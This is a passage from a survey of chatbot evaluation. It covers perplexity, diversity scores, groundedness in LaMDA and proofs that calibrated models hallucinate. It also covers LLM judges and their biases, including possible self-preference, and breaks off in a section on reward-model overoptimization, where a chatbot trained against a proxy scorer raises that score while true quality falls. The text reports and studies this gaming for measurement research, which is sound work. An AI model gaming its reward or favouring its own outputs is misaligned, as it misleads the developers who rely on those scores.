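The program that repeats its list would not fool a rater, but a system with very little variety might. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out that a model that copied sentences from its training data would get excellent ratings. Raters see one text at a time and can't tell that the model is unable to produce most of what people say. For the same reason, a chatbot that keeps giving the same safe answer, as GenericBot did, isn't marked down for sensibleness.

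Ordinary perplexity has the opposite weakness. It rises sharply when a model can't produce a good human reply, but it hardly changes when the model sometimes produces gibberish.

Hashimoto and colleagues combined the two in a score called HUSE, which measures how hard it is to tell a system's texts from human ones. The best possible guesser needs only the probability that a person would write each text and the probability that the model would, and answers "human" when the first is larger. The model's probability is easy to calculate, but the human one is unknown, so 20 crowd workers rated how typical each sentence was. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred.

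The HUSE evaluation used 100 human sentences and 100 generated ones for each system. A simple program guessed the origin of each sentence from its average rating and its log-probability divided by its length. HUSE is twice the program's error rate, so 0 means that the program can always tell the two kinds of text apart and 1 means that it can only guess at random. Running the same program on the ratings alone gives a quality score. Any accuracy the program gains from adding the model's probabilities must come from a lack of variety, so that gain is used to calculate a diversity score.

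The table shows what happened when they lowered the temperature for two tasks, replying to Reddit comments and writing headlines for news stories.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

The lower temperature raised the chatbot's ratings almost to those of a person, but most of the gain came with a loss of variety, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would overestimate the improvement. In one case, the headline system gave a very low probability to "NFL's Bills shake up front office", a human headline that raters found typical. The overall score for replies fell from 0.56 to 0.49, which could be chance with 200 sentences, but the fall for headlines is clear.

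Hashimoto and colleagues also criticise the common practice of computing perplexity from the network's full probabilities but collecting human ratings on beam-search output. The two scores then describe different systems, so good results on both don't show that any one system's replies are both varied and good. Google's Meena results have a milder form of this problem, because the perplexities describe the networks themselves, while the raters judged the most probable of 20 replies sampled at a temperature below 1.

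Whether lost variety matters depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues object that people make mistakes a good system shouldn't imitate, so matching people is the wrong aim for most systems. They propose scoring a system by its average rating plus its entropy times a weight, which would be large for conversation and small for translation. This makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to choose the weight. Neither approach replaces raters, and HUSE needs more of them than an ordinary evaluation because 20 people rate each sentence.

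### Testing text probability as a fluency score

Generative perplexity works best for ranking whole systems that nobody has tuned to exploit it. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* compares 12 trained models, nearly all of them diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Ordinary perplexity is impractical to calculate for most of these models, so researchers rely on generative perplexity instead. Nine people made a total of 300 pairwise comparisons of 35-word excerpts. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between generative perplexity and the human ranking is 0.66, about the same as the 0.67 for the best LLM judge in the study.

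Much of the disagreement comes from one model, CoBit-M, which had the lowest generative perplexity of the 12 but ranked ninth with human raters. Its samples overlapped with one another far more than those of the other models. Without CoBit-M, the correlation would be 0.89. All these correlations are rough, because there were only 12 models and a few dozen comparisons for each.

The agreement weakens when a system produces predictable text by other means. Among the 12 trained models, generative perplexity had a correlation of 0.90 with the LLM judge's ranking. Adding four programs that string common words or phrases together lowered the correlation to 0.46. Developers are unlikely to release such programs, but a decoding rule or training method that lowers perplexity can have a smaller effect of the same kind on a real model. With more refinement steps, CoBit-M's perplexity improved while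 its text moved further from the real data.

Perplexity has done much worse on single texts. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used human fluency ratings from an earlier study, in which models rewrote sentences to change the sentiment or remove offensive language. In English, GPT-2 perplexity had a correlation of 0.13 with the ratings for the first task and 0.06 for the second. Training GPT-2 further on the target style raised both only to 0.14. GPT-4, asked to rate fluency directly, reached 0.43 and 0.16. Modern models seldom write clumsy sentences, so the rewrites may have differed too little in fluency for any score to detect, which would also explain GPT-4's poor result on the second task.

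A more basic reason is that the probability of a sentence depends on its meaning as well as how well it is written. "The cat sleeps on the sofa" is more probable than "The cat sleep on the sofa", but it is also more probable than "The axolotl sleeps on the trombone", which is just as grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) derives three predictions from this idea, two of which matter for fluency scores. When two versions of a sentence have the same meaning, the difference in their log-probability should correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find them. Across sentences with different meanings, probability should not separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical.

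Recent experiments fit both predictions. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), every model tested gave the grammatical sentence of a matched pair a higher probability on average. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), log-probability could not reliably separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in a standard English test set, but a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity separated them fairly well. So the network encodes grammaticality, but the probability it gives a sentence also depends on everything else that makes the sentence likely.

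Probability can still be moderately useful when developers correct for these influences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a small neural network's scores correlated at 0.53 with people's average acceptability ratings. It also reports that people's ratings of sentences are closer together when they see the surrounding text, which leaves less variation for a score to predict. This is a complication for chatbots, whose replies always have a context.

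Length and vocabulary also make perplexity a less reliable measure of quality. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of methods for steering what a model writes, compares the perplexities of generated continuations. A repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place had the highest. Instruction-trained assistants got worse scores partly because their answers were shorter and used a richer vocabulary, so ranking models by perplexity would favour long-winded ones.

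Some researchers try to repair the score by adding a measure of variety. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) divides the squared share of distinct word pairs in a text by the logarithm of its perplexity, so a reply that repeats itself loses points. The formula would not penalize the list of 400 common tokens if the text ended before the list started again, because every pair of neighbouring words would be different. It also would not penalize a chatbot for giving every user the same varied paragraph, because it scores each text separately.

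## Groundedness and factual accuracy

A plausible falsehood can pass as sensible, so *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a family of Google chatbots of the same name, rates factual claims separately. Groundedness is the number of replies whose claims about the outside world authoritative sources can support, divided by the number of replies that make such claims. Informativeness divides the same number of supported replies by the number of all replies. If 80 of 100 replies make factual claims and sources support 60 of them, groundedness is 75% and informativeness is 60%.

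"That's a great idea" makes no factual claim, so it lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness. A chatbot that made one well-supported claim and otherwise kept to small talk would have perfect groundedness but very low informativeness.

"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" gives an example of a reply that makes sense but contains an invented claim. A user asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the first draft of the reply praised her later work and said she had inspired Miró. The draft is fluent and fits the question, but Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s, before Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

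A grounded reply can still be false, because its source can be wrong. Groundedness ratings also depend on how strictly raters compare a reply with its source. Thoppilan and colleagues describe a more precise procedure, Attributable to Identified Sources, in which raters first decide whether they can identify the information in a reply and then whether a source supports all of it. They also cite an automatic metric, Q², that performed about as well as human annotators in one study.

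### LaMDA's scores by size and training

Google trained LaMDA models of three sizes to predict the next token, then fine-tuned them. Crowd workers rated sensibleness and specificity on the 1,477 prompts from the Meena experiment. Three people judged the groundedness of each reply to 784 contexts from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia. Safety is the share of replies that broke none of Google's safety rules, measured on prompts that people wrote to provoke bad replies. All figures are percentages.

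| Version | Sensibleness | Specificity | Safety | Groundedness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 2 billion parameters | 76.6 | 46.5 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Pretrained, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Pretrained, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings, 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings and tools, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
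| Fine-tuned on ratings and tools, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Thoppilan and colleagues conclude that size alone improves quality but does little for safety. They expected this, because pretraining only improves next-token prediction, and the training text contains both safe and unsafe examples. Their figures show a weaker contrast, since the largest pretrained network scored 3.2 points higher than the smallest on safety and only 3.6 points higher on sensibleness. Groundedness rose by 12.9 points, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more uncommon facts. Even so, sources could not support four in ten of the largest network's factual replies.

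Fine-tuning helped more. Crowd workers rated replies, and the network learned to predict their ratings. The program then generated several candidates, dropped those with low predicted safety and returned the best remaining one. With both kinds of fine-tuning, the smallest network beat the largest pretrained one on sensibleness, specificity and safety, but not on groundedness.

For the second kind of fine-tuning, crowd workers looked up LaMDA's claims and corrected its replies, and the network learned to do the same. It drafts a reply, sends queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrites the draft to fit the results. In the Gascoigne conversation, it replaced the claim about Miró with one that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and added a link.

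Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make factual claims. For the largest network, this share rose from 74% to 85% when the team added tools. The share of all replies with unsupported claims fell only from about 24% to 23%, so the tools mostly helped the chatbot make more claims that sources supported.

People who could use the same tools still did far better than LaMDA on groundedness and informativeness, though LaMDA was more informative than people without the tools. The crowd workers had little training and no incentive to write good replies, so experts might have been further ahead. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in a blog post also titled *LaMDA*, note that the team designed the safety and groundedness tests to be especially difficult, so the 73.2% is not an estimate of how LaMDA would do in ordinary conversation.

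Two years after Meena, Thoppilan and colleagues at Google again paid for human ratings. They list perplexity among the automatic metrics that may not correlate well with human judgement.

### Why low perplexity does not imply truth

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that we should expect a model that predicts text well to hallucinate, which they define as making plausible but false statements.

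1. The model is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. For a language model, statements it generates with a given probability must on average turn up that often in real text.

2. The facts are arbitrary. Nobody can work out from other facts that a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn its rules.

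3. The training text contains no errors, and each document states at most one fact. Real text is worse, so this premise favours the model.

4. There are far more plausible false statements than true ones. The woman ate one lunch that day and could have eaten thousands of others.

5. After training, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than any other.

The next step uses the Good–Turing estimate from statistics: the chance that the next fact someone writes down is new is about equal to the share of training facts that occurred exactly once. If half of the lunch reports in the training text are one-offs, about half of future reports will also be new. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen reports about half of its probability. It cannot distinguish the true unseen reports from the false ones, and nearly all possible ones are false, so about half of the reports it generates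 will be made up. The facts it saw once indicate how many it never saw, and are not themselves the ones it gets wrong.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - c - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here m is the share of training facts that occur once, c measures how far the model is from calibration, F and H are the numbers of true and false statements, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large. The bound could not be much higher, because the researchers construct a calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most m.

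Perplexity favours the inventive model. Suppose a cautious model puts 99.9% of its probability on lunch reports from its training text, and a calibrated one puts 50% there. Both spread the rest over unseen reports. If half of future reports are new, the cautious model's average surprise per report is higher by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx 2.76$$

One model's perplexity on ten-token reports is about 32% higher than the calibrated model's, but the first model invents a report about one time in a thousand, while the calibrated model does so about half the time.

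Calibration and low perplexity are different properties, since a model that gives every string the same probability can be calibrated but useless. But training for low perplexity pushes a model toward calibration, because if the model gives some group of statements too much probability, scaling that probability down lowers its average surprise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in a 2025 follow-up, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also point out that a model that exactly matched its error-free training distribution would make no errors, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data.

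### The 2025 extension and the objections

The follow-up extends the first proof to include questions from a user and the option to answer "I don't know". It treats a language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of true and false statements. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the classifier can only guess and is wrong about half the time, so the model will almost always be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

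Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that developers don't release pretrained models as they are, and that post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance. A program with a fixed list of answers that otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

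"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the errors that survive post-training to the way developers grade models. If a correct answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper proposes adding a penalty for wrong answers and stating it in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Search doesn't remove the problem, because the same grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

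Training a model on human ratings may also teach it to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Other objections concern the proof's assumptions. Kalai and Vempala concede that real facts overlap and are rarely completely arbitrary, and that real text might lower the minimum rate. The proof also doesn't cover facts that occur many times. Most books and articles are mentioned in several places, so invented references probably have other causes, such as limits on how much a network can store.

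*Innovation* (2026) strengthens the result that calibrated models must hallucinate and derives new lower bounds on the hallucination rate. It also examines a version of the bound that drops part of the fifth premise. That version becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough, so on its own it might suggest that more data could eliminate hallucination.

The formula is less useful for predicting a particular model's rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled experiments that the weights on its terms varied considerably with the model's type and size and with the data. But they reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model, concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, which is the trade-off the theory predicts.

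### Perplexity and hallucination in the same chatbots

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) give a rare direct comparison in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They fine-tuned a network called BART on Wizard of Wikipedia, with and without a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages. Among the versions with retrieval, RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for each token it writes, DPR-Poly ranks the passages a second time, and FiD-RAG combines all the passages before it starts to write. Researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 replies per chatbot on topics absent from the training data, and could see the reference reply and the text its writer had used.

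The table shows each chatbot's perplexity and the percentage of its replies that raters found consistent (making sense both in context and on their own), engaging or partly false. Knowledge F1 measures how much the words in a reply overlap with the text that the person had used. The chatbots with retrieval used five passages.

| Chatbot | Perplexity | Consistent | Engaging | Partly false | Knowledge F1 |
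|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 18.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 | 68.2 | 15.0 |
| RAG-Token | 14.5 | 85.3 | 77.4 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| RAG-Token with DPR-Poly | 13.2 | 89.3 | 77.9 | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| FiD-RAG | 13.5 | 90.1 | 78.0 | 7.9 | 27.8 |

The chatbot without retrieval made sense in about four out of five replies and was the most engaging, but two-thirds of its replies contained something false. In one reply, it named "Love Me Do" as its favourite work by Elvis Presley and dated it to 1999. Ratings of sense and appeal would hardly have distinguished this chatbot from the others.

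Retrieval lowered perplexity by a wide margin here, though it had raised it in BlenderBot. People wrote these reference replies with Wikipedia open, so the right passage makes their words easier to predict. But among the chatbots with retrieval, the one with the lowest perplexity had the most false replies. Raising the number of passages from 5 to 25 lowered RAG-Token's perplexity, while its share of partly false replies rose from 17.0% to 21.5%. With 100 replies, that rise could be chance, but FiD-RAG's share rose from 7.9% to 19.8%, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

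Knowledge F1 fell when Shuster and colleagues added passages, which was the correct direction, and they recommend reporting it. However, it ranks RAG-Token and the DPR-Poly version in the wrong order, and it requires a record of what the person had read. Because it measures word overlap, a reply that copied a passage but changed one date would lose very little of its score.

### Guessing by the leading models in late 2026

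Tests of current assistants usually count false answers directly. AA-Omniscience, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on more than 40 topics. In its 2025 announcement of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

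Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates on the current version, both 4%.

A low rate doesn't show wide knowledge, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is a small share of the total but more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

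Developers can make a model guess less without reducing its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures predate the current version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they are not strictly comparable with the Gemini models' 4%. The gap is still very large, and fluency ratings would reveal little of it, because all of these models write fluent English. The firm's overall ranking now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate, which partly makes the change in grading that Kalai and colleagues asked for.

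Readers can't rely on a model's tone to spot its errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a rater who trusted every unhedged answer would still have accepted many false ones.

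## Language models as judges

Perplexity can't measure the quality of a chatbot's replies, and word overlap measures it badly. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Ryan Lowe and colleagues collected human ratings of chatbot replies and trained a neural network, ADEM, to predict the rating from the conversation, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply. ADEM's scores followed people's ratings of single replies more closely than BLEU scores did.

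Later trained scorers also beat word overlap. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with three people's ratings of 1,800 replies from three collections of conversations. A trained scorer called CMN correlated with the ratings at 0.45 to 0.55, while no version of BLEU exceeded 0.36.

LLM judges are appealing largely because they need only a prompt that describes the task, while a trained scorer needs examples from the kind of conversation it will grade. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) review the shift from word overlap to comparisons of meaning and then to LLM judges. They find that LLM judges often agree with people better than the older scores do, but that this agreement varies a lot between tasks.

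### One judging run

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, tested chatbots that play an assigned character. One of their prompts describes a museum tour guide who loves fancy tea, has a big library at home and is partly deaf. It also contains the conversation so far, in which the other speaker has just mentioned having a tough mother, and three candidate replies. One reply offers sympathy, one asks what the other person does for a living, and one says that the speaker is a hearing-impaired tour guide.

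The prompt then asks for a score from 1 to 5 for the overall quality of each reply, or for a ranking of the three. A ranking can separate two replies that would both score 4, but it doesn't show whether either is good. Developers can also show the judge only two replies and ask which is better, as human raters do with whole conversations in ACUTE-Eval.

"Overall quality" doesn't specify what counts as good, so many prompts include a rubric, a list of criteria. Zhao and colleagues asked for a score between 0 and 5 based on naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, and briefly defined each. Some prompts also include a reference reply for comparison.

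The judge generates its answer token by token, and a program extracts the score. If the tokens are sampled, the same reply can get a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. On 600 replies from one of the three collections, GPT-3.5's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.45 under one published judging method and at 0.63 under another.

### Is a judge's score objective?

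Perplexity is objective in that two developers who test the same model on the same text will get the same number. An LLM judge's score can change with the prompt and from run to run. It also depends on human opinion, because the judge learned from text that people wrote and usually from people's preferences in post-training.

Human ratings are also the usual standard for testing a judge. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) measure how often a judge's answer fits a panel of people at least as well as a panel member's answer does. They prove that the best possible judge on this measure gives the majority's label or, on a numerical scale, the panel's average score. Such a judge would therefore copy any mistakes that most of the panel made.

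Some questions have correct answers that don't depend on raters' opinions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used photographs with known correct labels. People identified them correctly 94% of the time, and nine combinations of model and prompt did at least as well. Sensibleness is also partly independent of raters' opinions, since a reply can contain a factual error that most raters miss. Engagingness is defined by how much people want to keep talking, so a model judging it can at best reproduce people's ratings, which reflect the tastes of whoever gave them.

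### Agreement with people in recent studies

Recent correlations between LLM judges and people range from about zero to 0.94. Besides the work on open-ended chat and assigned characters, three 2026 papers give figures. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*) checked judges on everyday conversations before using one to train a model. Meng, Chen and colleagues (*StoryMI*) had language models simulate counselling sessions, which two clinical psychology experts rated. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*) studied spoken customer service for shops and phone companies.

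| Conversations and qualities | Human ratings | Judges | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat, overall | 1,800 replies, 3 raters | GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.45 to 0.68 |
| Assigned characters, overall | 20 conversations, 2 raters | o1, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 to 0.65 |
| Everyday conversation: same meaning and information as the real reply | 50 replies | Claude Opus 4.5 | above 0.5 |
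| Everyday conversation: intention, style | 50 replies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.34, 0.35 |
| Counselling: depth, progress | 120 dialogues, 2 experts | GPT-5-Nano, GLM-5 | 0.31 to 0.54 |
| Counselling: coherence, naturalness, empathy, method | 120 dialogues, 2 experts | GPT-5-Nano, GLM-5 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Voice agents, retail | 120 conversations, 1 rater's scores | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 0.91, 0.94 |
| Voice agents, telecoms | 122 conversations, 1 rater's scores | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 0.30, 0.59 |

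The retail figures look the best, but they are little evidence that the judge and the rater agree on single conversations. Singh and colleagues averaged the scores on each of ten measures, such as how efficiently the agent used its turns, and correlated the ten human averages with the judge's ten. The correlation can be high if the judge and the rater agree on which measures tend to have high scores, even if they disagree on which conversations went well. One measure, the number of turns the agent needed to recover from an error, also has a much larger average than the rest, so it strongly affects the correlation. Without it, the published averages give correlations of about 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.76 for GPT-5.

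In telecoms, the judges and the rater disagreed most about safety. The rater gave the agents an average of 0.99 for handling irreversible actions safely, while each judge gave them about 0.19. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to cases such as locked SIM cards, where the agent should pass the customer to a person. The judges sometimes treated the handoff as caution and sometimes as failure to finish the job.

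The mix of replies also affects the correlation. Zhao and colleagues drew their test replies from collections that contain both good replies and adversarial ones, which reuse words from the conversation but don't fit it. Telling these apart is easier than ranking several good replies, so the correlations are probably higher than they would be for a good chatbot's output. Similarly, Oliva and colleagues cite earlier work in which older metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to separate medium ones from good ones.

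Even on this easier task, judges rejected good replies more often than they accepted bad ones. In one collection, GPT-4 recognised 97% of the adversarial replies but accepted only 80% of the good ones, perhaps because a good reply can take the conversation in an unexpected direction. A small network that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same collection recognised 90% of the adversarial replies and accepted 92% of the good ones. Combining the small network with an LLM judge raised the correlation with human ratings to about 0.73 to 0.75, so trained scorers are still useful. The judges could also be too lenient. When rating answers to a question about a weekend in Paris, one judge gave 4.3 out of 5 to a reply that praised the Great Wall and the Chinese food, and 4.5 to a reply about the Eiffel Tower.

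Rater noise explains much of the result for assigned characters. The average correlation between one person and one judge was 0.43 on scores and 0.46 on rankings, though Zhang and Traum describe the agreement between people and judges as very high. Their two human raters, one of whom was Traum, correlated with each other at only 0.44 and 0.52, so the judges agreed with a person about as well as another person did. If 0.44 is the reliability of one person's scores, a perfect metric would correlate with those scores at about 0.66, so the judges still had room to improve. The sample is also only 20 conversations, so the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.44 runs from about 0 to 0.74.

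Noise can't explain the counselling results in the same way. The experts agreed most closely on whether a session followed the counselling method, with a kappa of 0.79, yet the two judges' scores on this correlated with the experts' at only 0.11 and 0.17. Meng and colleagues argue that a judge can recognise whether a conversation explores a problem and makes progress, but misses subtler qualities such as empathy and authenticity. A lack of variation in the judges' scores may also contribute, since both gave the sessions GPT-5-Nano wrote an average empathy score of at least 4.9 out of 5.

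Gandhi and colleagues found a similar split in everyday conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at judging whether two replies had the same meaning than at judging intention or style. But with their sample of only 50 replies, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.56, so the gap between 0.34 and a little over 0.5 could easily be chance.

### Length, answer order and related models

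*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on guidance Google published for developers in October. The guidance warns that judges tend to favour longer, more confident answers, that swapping the order of two answers can change the verdict, and that judges may overrate their own answers or those of models from the same family. It also describes a halo effect, in which good formatting raises the scores for unrelated qualities. The article gives no figures for the size of these biases.

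A judge can agree with human ratings and still be biased toward long answers, because people may have the same bias. Raters preferred BlenderBot when its replies had to be at least 20 tokens long, and a judge that only counted words would have agreed. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that any test based on human labels has trouble with a bias that people and judges share. Some developers correct for length, as in one version of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare models' answers.

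Order bias is easier to measure and remove. Suppose a judge picks the reply it sees first 60% of the time when two replies are equally good. If a developer always puts the new chatbot's reply first, the new chatbot wins 60% of the comparisons without being any better. Running every comparison in both orders brings its win rate back to 50% but doubles the number of judgments.

Meng and colleagues tested whether a model inflates scores for its own work. GPT-5-Nano had written some of the counselling sessions and judged all of them, so they had an unrelated model, GLM-5, judge them too. GPT-5-Nano gave its own sessions an average of 4.45 and GLM-5 gave them 4.69, so the researchers concluded that GPT-5-Nano had not inflated its scores.

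The scores for the other models make this conclusion less certain. GPT-5-Nano scored its own sessions only a quarter of a point lower than GLM-5 did. It scored the sessions written by Phi-4 and LLaMA 3.1, the two models that GLM-5 rated closest to GPT-5-Nano, about half a point lower than GLM-5 did. It also ranked its own sessions first, while GLM-5 ranked Phi-4's first. These results are consistent with a mild preference for its own work, although six models are too few to establish one.

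Google recommends three checks: run the judge several times on the same output, compare it with experts using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa, and use at least two different models. The chance correction matters most when nearly all replies are good. If 95% of a chatbot's replies are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but it never catches an error and its kappa is 0.

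### The Alternative Annotator Test

A correlation has no natural cut-off above which a judge is good enough, and even a careful human rater would not agree perfectly with the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore designed the Alternative Annotator Test, which compares the judge with individual people and gives a yes or no answer. The test has five steps.

1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 examples, and the judge labels the same examples.

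2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each example, a program checks how well the judge's label matches the remaining people's labels and how well the excluded person's label matches them. For categories, it uses the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it uses the typical distance from their scores.

3. The program calculates the share of examples on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the excluded person did. It also calculates the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both shares.

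4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance exists because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

5. The program repeats this with each person set aside in turn and applies a stricter threshold for significance, because several related tests produce more false positives. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

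The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 replies the judge matched the other raters better on 15, the excluded person did on 20, and they tied on 65. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. With the ε of 0.2 used for experts, the judge wins (p is about 0.006). With the ε of 0.1 used for crowd workers, it doesn't (p is about 0.20). A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

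Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which three experts had compared pairs of conversations between a user and a chatbot. MT-Bench is the closest of the ten to an ordinary chatbot evaluation, but it has only 120 examples, so the test was less likely to detect a good judge there.

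Results also varied between qualities within a dataset. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, experts rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers on ten qualities. All six model judges passed the test on sensitivity but failed it on four other qualities, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. This fits the counselling results.

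The test and the correlations can rank models differently. On ratings of summaries, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, the lowest of the six models. Yet 62% of the time, it matched the other raters at least as well as a randomly chosen person did, more often than any other model. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but did so only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced scores. When most summaries get similar ratings, a judge can stay close to the raters without telling good summaries from bad.

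Omar and colleagues, including all three designers of the original test, published a successor in November 2026 because the original needs the same people to label every example, and crowd workers often label only a few each. The new test draws three human labels for each example, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates agreement among the three, using Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the data. A judge passes if the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

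The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. Judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best prompt for each judge, the number rose to 95, although trying up to five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, so these newer models still failed on some datasets. In a dataset about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90. When a judge replaced one of the three people, alpha fell to 0.61 or lower, and every model failed.

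Passing the test means little if the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that gave random labels could pass when alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Meena's ratings would meet this standard, but most of the datasets in which people chose between generated outputs would not.

### Training a chatbot against a judge

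Passing such a test shows that a judge can replace a rater on the replies in the sample. Once developers train a chatbot to get high scores from the judge, the replies change, and the judge may no longer agree with the raters. Post-training often relies on a reward model, a scorer trained on people's preferences much as ADEM was trained on their ratings.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this goes wrong. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised a chatbot against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the program simply generated many replies and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's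 score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

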